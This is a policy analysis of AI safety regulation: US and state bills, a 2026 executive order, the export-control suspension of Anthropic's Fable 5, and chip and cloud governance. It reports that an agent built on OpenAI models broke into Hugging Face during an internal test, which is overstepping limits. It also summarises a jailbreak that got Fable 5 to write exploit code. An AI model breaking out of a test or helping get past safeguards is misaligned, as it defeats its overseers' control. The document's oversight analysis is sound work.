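Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a threshold close to FRONTIER's: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to petition a federal court to stop the model.

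The evaluator would report on Model A by Friday, January 15, leaving Commerce a weekend to prepare a case before the release on Monday. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

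The draft's evaluators would also be less closely regulated. They would register with Commerce and certify themselves, but would need no licence and have no federal standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which seems likely if developers choose and pay them.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security than FRONTIER's, and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said that the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

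On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes well beyond the draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models.

### The designs compared

| Law or proposal | Scope | Who checks | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Penalty or other sanction |
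|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly large frontier developers | The developer; also auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | Report due by release in California | Release can go ahead, with a possible fine | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer, though the Commission can step in later | Code's report due by release, or 15 business days later after an interim version | Release can go ahead, with a possible fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal |
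| China's filing | Public services that could shape opinion | The company, then the internet regulator | The internet regulator | Filing before launch | No launch | Suspension of the service |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an order | 72 hours to refer an imminent risk | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
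| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | The federal regulator | Approval before release | No release | Approval withheld |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including internal use | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary can block | Tests before internal or public use | No release unless the model meets federal standards | Civil penalties, liability and emergency orders |
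| American AI Security Act | Advanced models | The government | The government | 30 days, extendable | Release goes ahead | No release during the review |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Self-certified evaluators | A federal court | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Release goes ahead | Court order |

### How long a developer can wait

The case for requiring approval is that some harms are irreversible and no fine could make up for them. A company that needs approval to launch also has a strong reason to answer questions fully, whereas one that has already launched loses little by answering slowly.

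But approval takes time. The FDA needs six to ten months to review a drug. If an AI model waited that long, at the current pace of progress the newest models by its release could handle tasks roughly three to seven times as long as those it could handle. In the meantime, customers would go without its benefits, and so would security teams that need strong models to find flaws before attackers do.

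A 30-day wait is much easier to justify, since time horizons grow by only about a fifth in that time. Developers also accept longer waits voluntarily. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also suggested that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. A 30-day review before release looks manageable by comparison, provided the regulator finishes on time.

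The regulator needs enough staff to finish its reviews. Suppose six developers each submit a model every two months, and a team of six officials spends 20 working days on each model. The 36 reviews a year would occupy about 20 full-time officials, a tiny fraction of the FAA's certification staff. But if every new tool and every altered filter also needed approval, the number of reviews could easily rise tenfold, and the regulator would need about 200 specialists, whom AI companies would also be trying to hire.

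A workable law therefore has to define which changes count. The July FRONTIER text covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. This test is slightly circular, because somebody has to think about the risk to know whether the rule applies. The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary to write clearer criteria.

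When a regulator falls behind, what happens to a model depends on the law's default. If developers can release models unless the regulator objects, a shortage of staff means some go out unexamined, whereas if they need approval, it creates a queue. US drug law moved from the first default to the second. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA hadn't objected in time, but since 1962 it has needed actual approval. For AI, the better default probably depends on whether anyone can undo the release. If the regulator misses its deadline, the law could reasonably allow the release of a hosted model such as Model A, since an official could still order the developer to withdraw it, but it shouldn't allow a developer to publish the weights of a model that might help people make pathogens.

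### Small developers and large ones

A big company can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in revenue. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state rules are particularly costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In a press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents FRONTIER's spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators.

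The thresholds should protect ordinary start-ups, since very few will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations. But they leave gaps. A developer that had spent $900 million on a very capable model would have to report incidents to the government and publish a report at release, but it would not need an auditor or a verifier. The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with half the computation, that model could fall outside the law altogether.

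Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still only a framework, would be much harder on newcomers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a firm with ten employees could need a charter before it had built anything dangerous. A licence for particular models is easier to defend because the burden depends on what a company has made.

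### Who can misuse the power to block

A government that can block a model can also punish a company it dislikes or influence what models tell people. China's filing tests, which include questions about "socialist core values", are an example of such influence. American companies have reason to worry about being punished. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them only after a standoff, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration.

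Requiring a court order gives the most protection against this kind of abuse, but it leaves the model on the market until the court rules. FRONTIER's emergency orders are a better compromise. The Secretary can act within days but must state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The order expires, Congress receives a copy, and the developer can challenge it in court. The bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would limit improvised measures.

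Licensing is more exposed to politics. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary who licenses FRONTIER's verifiers, so an administration could try to remove a verifier whose findings it disliked. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. Such a watchdog might limit political influence, but it would also need to be independent of the AI industry.

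### Models that never go on sale

A rule that applies only to release leaves out models that a company keeps for itself. Model A's developer could cancel the launch, avoid the approval process, and keep using the model to write its successor's training code. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, notes that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories aren't always the ones the public sees. The bill would monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own.

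The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a bill can miss this problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

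FRONTIER would require verifiers to assess internal use and would allow emergency orders to stop it. SAFE goes further by requiring tests before internal use begins. Checking at that point is better, because a model that can break out of a test or speed up the development of its successor is dangerous even before release. But earlier testing would interfere more with research, since staff might have to wait for government testers before trying a new model. A reasonable compromise would be to require the full check only when early tests show a large jump in ability.

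Some members of Congress think no testing regime is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### State laws and the next Congress

The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It was aimed partly at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised version would override only weaker state laws, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would now override stronger ones.

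CCIA, whose members are technology companies, wants a single national rulebook. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. At the December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states can exceed seems better for now. The state laws have similar requirements, so a developer could meet most of them with one thorough record, and states could strengthen their rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

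Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Unless Congress acts before January 18, Model A's developer can publish its report, disclose the jailbreak and release the model the same day.

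## Controlling who may use a finished model

The US government has some power over who may use a finished model, even without new legislation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models that were already on the market, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer the same day. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary.

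### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on June 2 and is mainly about hacking. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

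The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. Early access lets a bank or power company find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have an equally good tool. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

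The government's 30 days come before partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If Model A's developer wanted partners to have the model for two weeks before its release on January 18, the government's 30 days would have to start on December 5, 44 days before the release. The original proposal was a 90-day review. David Sacks, who still had influence after leaving the White House, secured the shorter period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

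The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the legal basis for a licence, but another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't detect Model A's worst known fault, the jailbreak that gets the model to help with pathogens.

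### The unpublished framework

In early August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then went through it with invited companies on August 4.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer has to limit its own employees' access. That limit would inconvenience Model A's developer, whose engineers already rely on the model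 for their own work.

Officials asked to receive models as close to launch as possible (Fortune, 2026). Testing this late lets the government examine nearly the same version that customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious fault.

Companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The White House's cyber office has since declined to produce key documents for the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The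 Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two models shared the same weights, as the later 5.1 versions did with each other. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AISI and private groups had spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to attack Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

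Amazon researchers then found a narrower weakness. By prompting Fable 5 in a certain way, they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

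On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). His letter also covered those institutions' foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

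| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US institutions, with Anthropic and the government discussing more |

### What changed the decision

During those weeks, Anthropic gave the government a fix for the weakness and new evidence about it, gathered by trying the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

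To fix the problem, Anthropic used the behaviour in Amazon's report to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

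The blocking rate matters because a user can keep trying. If 1% of independent attempts get through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At the 99.9% blocking rate that CyberScoop gives, the chance is about 10%. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Either rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and is little evidence of how often other techniques would be blocked.

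Lutnick wrote in a June 26 letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but he has not publicly identified a test that the models had failed on June 12 and later passed. Outsiders know about Amazon's report and CAISI's tests mainly through Anthropic's summaries. Anthropic says the June 12 letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence by that evening.

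Anthropic's comparison is a strong argument against the restriction. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was still available, to find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Officials could reasonably have worried that a way around one safeguard would lead to a way around others, and that might have justified suspending access for a few days while testers checked. The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards and limited it to vetted partners. A method for getting past Fable 5's filters therefore changed little about Mythos 5's risks.

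### GPT-5.6 and what "voluntary" means

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements and argues that the voluntary scheme now works like a licence.

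The White House says that participation is voluntary. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies used to control their own partner lists, which now reportedly need government approval. Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also weakens the White House's claim.

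The order didn't require OpenAI to wait, as the White House says. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, even though officials had previewed them before release. That made a request from the same government hard to refuse. At least for these models in June and July, the government seems to have decided in practice who could use them and when. It is much less clear whether it will do this for every new model, partly because the framework is secret.

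The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the president having this power without public rules or explicit authority from Congress. It gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and refuses the other. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

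### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Fable 5's weights didn't have to cross one for people abroad to use the model. A customer in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's service and receives an answer without ever having a copy of the model. Reddie describes this as exporting access to a capability without exporting the technology.

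The government's case relies partly on the "deemed export" rule. Under US rules, giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same American office. If using a model is like receiving such knowledge, Anthropic would need a licence to let a Canadian employee in San Francisco use Mythos 5. Lutnick's June 26 letter expressly exempted deemed exports to the approved institutions' foreign staff, which suggests Commerce took this view.

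This argument has some merit, since a foreign hacker who gets a working exploit from a hosted model doesn't need the weights. But the restriction covered every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, and most answers contain nothing that export law would control. A narrower rule could control only particular kinds of output. Reddie says the question is still open, and Anthropic chose not to challenge the controls in court.

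A lawsuit from Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, might settle what counts as an export. Legion says that losing access to the Anthropic models significantly harmed its business. The government has since lifted the controls, so a judge might dismiss the case without deciding the question.

Even if the controls were lawful, nationality is a poor way to decide who can safely use a model. If Anthropic could have checked passports on June 12, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British engineer on Anthropic's safety team could not. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, so it may be able to apply a similar order more selectively next time.

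### Meeting a secret standard

A developer can't plan tests for a threshold it doesn't know. OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with the inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them more predictable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote after the August meeting that the country still lacked a "statutory, predictable process", as quoted in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

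The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for trusted partners, so a water company that is turned down can't tell whether it failed a security check or was overlooked.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on developers for money, but they would be less independent of the NSA, which is part of the department that funds them.

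Some secrecy is justified because published test questions soon lose their value and might show attackers which targets officials worry about most. But the government could keep them secret and still publish which abilities it tests, how long a review may take, what happens if a model crosses the threshold, and how a developer can appeal. The order already allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but giving developers a right to see the result and the reasons for it would be much more useful.

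Part of the problem in June was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale is a sensible starting point, but the companies drafting it would benefit from low scores, so the government's own experts should set the level at which the government acts.

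### Purchasing conditions

A government can also refuse to buy a model that lacks a satisfactory safety testing record. This is milder than an export control because the developer can still sell to everyone else. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was developing rules that would require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

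Purchasing conditions are fairly easy to justify, since any careful customer asks for evidence before buying. They most influence companies that want government contracts and have little effect on developers that sell mainly to consumers. They also depend on agencies' willingness to reject a product. In February, more than 30 civic and public interest groups told the White House's budget office that xAI's Grok was incompatible with the administration's purchasing requirements because of its inaccurate, racist and sexually exploitative output. The Agriculture Department is nevertheless sponsoring xAI's application for a high-level federal security authorisation, and several other agencies use Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

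The government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military could use its models, and it has proposed contract terms that would let agencies use AI tools for any lawful purpose. A developer that wanted those contracts would have a reason to remove restrictions, even if its testing had shown they were needed. Purchasing rules would be safer if they required particular test results and let developers keep their own limits.

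### Once the weights are public

Commerce's order took effect within hours because every Fable 5 user depended on Anthropic's service. But anyone can download Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that completed CAISI and AISI's simulated network attack once, and run it on their own computers. If someone found a far more dangerous use for it, Moonshot couldn't cut off people running their own copies or make them install a new filter. An order to Moonshot would at most stop it from offering more downloads, and people who already had the file could keep sharing it.

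The White House framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models. One would let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would add Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. These measures could stop a bank from using Kimi K3 but would do little to stop a criminal who had downloaded it.

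Trusted-partner access gives the partners an advantage only until an open model can find the same flaws. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models in CAISI and AISI's tests, so restricting the strongest closed models can still give defenders some time. It gives them no extra time when an open model already has the ability. Kimi K2.7, for example, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

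Critics disagree about who gains from the exemption for open models. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Fortune that customers might prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. The June suspension supports his view, at least for customers abroad. A Canadian company that lost Fable 5 for 19 days has a good reason to choose a model that no government can switch off, and further restrictions on hosted models may push some customers towards open ones.

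A safety review is therefore most valuable for an open model before its developer publishes the weights. Yet the framework exempts open models and reviews closed ones, which a developer can withdraw. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That would cover American developers that chose to take part, but a voluntary American scheme gives Moonshot little reason to submit its next model.

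## Making chips and cloud computing depend on the record

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but its developer will need thousands of advanced chips to train the next one. Several researchers have therefore proposed cutting off access to chips and cloud computing for companies or countries that neglect safety. No government has adopted such a rule, but the United States already controls where advanced chips go and tightened those controls in November 2026, so it has much of what it would need to add a safety condition.

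### Counting the chips

Advanced chips are harder to copy and easier to count than data and training methods, because they are physical objects that come from a handful of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares them with nuclear materials. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in producing an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also estimates that these chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones, cars or office computers.

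A large training run needs a lot of them. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would complete:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would therefore take about 32,000 chips.

| Training computation | Chips needed | Where the figure appears |
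|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 for a month | The lowest threshold in recent treaty proposals |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 for 90 days | The EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 for 90 days | California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 64 million for 90 days | Belfield's estimate of what may be possible by 2030 |

The first row comes from *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which found that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than national laws do. A threshold of 10²¹ would give up the main advantage of controlling chips, because inspectors would have to track small businesses and university departments as well as a few giant data centres. A threshold can also be too high. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, is equivalent to 100,000 of these chips, so the 32,000 in the example would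 have fallen below it.

Far fewer chips can run a finished model. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a copy with room to spare. The 32,000 chips could run 2,000 such copies. Smaller models need even fewer chips, and people already run compressed ones on consumer hardware, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

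Controlling access to chips is therefore a much better way to regulate training than use. A regulator could still cut off a popular service, because a company needs a large data centre to serve millions of people. But someone with a stolen or published model needs only a few chips to attack a target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated network cost $168, and no limit on bulk purchases would stop someone from spending so little.

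A developer also needs the chips before it has a model to test, so a rule can't demand test results for the model the chips will train. It could instead require the record of the developer's previous model, a risk assessment for the planned training run, and a plan for testing during and after the run. Suppose Model A's developer wants to rent 32,000 chips from March 2027 to train a successor. Model A's record would be the best evidence of how careful the developer is, especially the part about how the developer handled January's jailbreak.

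Such a rule would also have to require a complete and honest record rather than proof of safety. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AISI as saying that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Many AI developers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these providers help enforce AI rules, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for money laundering. They argue that regulators rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves and have few ways to detect a false or missing report. A cloud provider has independent information because it bills the customer and monitors its own hardware.

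If Model A's developer rented its chips, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The provider verifies who the developer is.
2. From the size and pattern of the work, the provider recognises a large training run and records how much computation it uses.
3. The provider checks these figures against what the developer has told the regulator, and checks that the developer has any licence the law requires.
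4. If the licence is missing or the figures don't match, the provider tells the regulator and can refuse the job or cut it off.

A regulator would have to read the testing record before granting a licence, because a cloud provider can't judge it. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from ordinary use, and measure the computation, without reading a customer's data. But a provider can't yet confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without looking at the customer's code and data, so it could catch a developer that trained a model in secret, but not one that filed a false record.

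Executive Order 14110 had begun to give cloud providers part of this job by calling for them to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend both measures to domestic customers, since an American company can also train a dangerous model.

The weakest part of the design is that many providers and developers are partners, or the same company. Google, for example, builds frontier models and rents out chips. Heim and colleagues say that a company shouldn't escape the rules by classing its computing as internal, but its checks on itself would hardly be independent. A partner may also be reluctant to act. Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic, did report the weakness its researchers found in Fable 5, but it had much less to lose by doing so than by cutting off a major customer. So a government would need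 the power to inspect and penalise the providers too.

Developers could also rent their computing somewhere less strict. Heim and colleagues accept that their plan depends on many countries adopting it.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make countries want to adopt common rules. Governments would agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and set up an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the body that oversees civil aviation. Each country's own regulator would apply the standards to its companies. The organisation would check whether the regulator was doing its job and, if so, certify the country.

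Certified countries would ban imports of goods that depend on an uncertified country's AI, and they could also stop selling that country specialised chips. The import ban would mean that the uncertified country's companies lost customers even if they already had all the chips they needed.

Under this design, Model A's record would go to the national regulator, which would verify it and could stop the company. The international organisation would not need to see the record. Trager and colleagues prefer this because it keeps developers' secrets in their own countries and lets officials respond quickly to violations. A country with too few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

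Trade penalties often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose eventually making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. That should help, although the largest economies could still agree not to enforce the penalties.

The penalty could also harm companies that had tested their models thoroughly, because the whole country could lose its certificate if Model A's regulator approved every record without reading it. A government would have a strong reason to fund its regulator properly, but other governments might hesitate to punish an important trading partner over one weak office, so smaller penalties for smaller failures would be more credible.

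### A treaty for chips

Belfield proposes a similar system with access to chips as the main incentive. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. An International AI Agency would write safeguards for frontier AI and monitor how well countries followed them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. Only the few countries that make the chips and the equipment used to produce them would need to participate actively.

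Each country would introduce safety tests in stages through its own law. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case for each run, and they might eventually need approval to start. After training, they would share their test results, and outsiders would run their own tests. The national regulator could then decide whether to allow release. It could also stop a company that refused to take part from accumulating chips, and countries that export chips could withhold them from any country without such a system.

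The agreement would begin with a registry of advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Members would next track who was responsible for each chip and carry out random audits, and then require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from non-participants only in the last stage. This order makes sense because nobody can enforce a limit on chips they can't find.

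Withholding chips takes time to work. A country that already owned 32,000 chips could still complete the training run in the example. Belfield answers that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. The threat is therefore serious for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous run that was about to start.

Building the institutions would take even longer. The nuclear agency took more than a decade after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades. If AI keeps improving at close to its present pace, countries will have to rely mostly on national rules in the meantime.

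### What American chip rules require

The broadest American attempt to control chips was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). An exception let exporters send chips to 18 allies and partners without a licence. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) likened the system to wartime rationing. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries got nothing, and dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, had national limits.

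A data-centre company in one of those countries could get more than six times the national limit if the Commerce Department certified it. To qualify, it had to review its compliance programme and its business with arms-embargoed countries. It didn't have to show that anyone had tested the models its customers would train.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance Commerce issued instead, including a policy statement on chips for training AI models and advice on preventing diversion.

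Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to China. A Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, 2026 aims to stop this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

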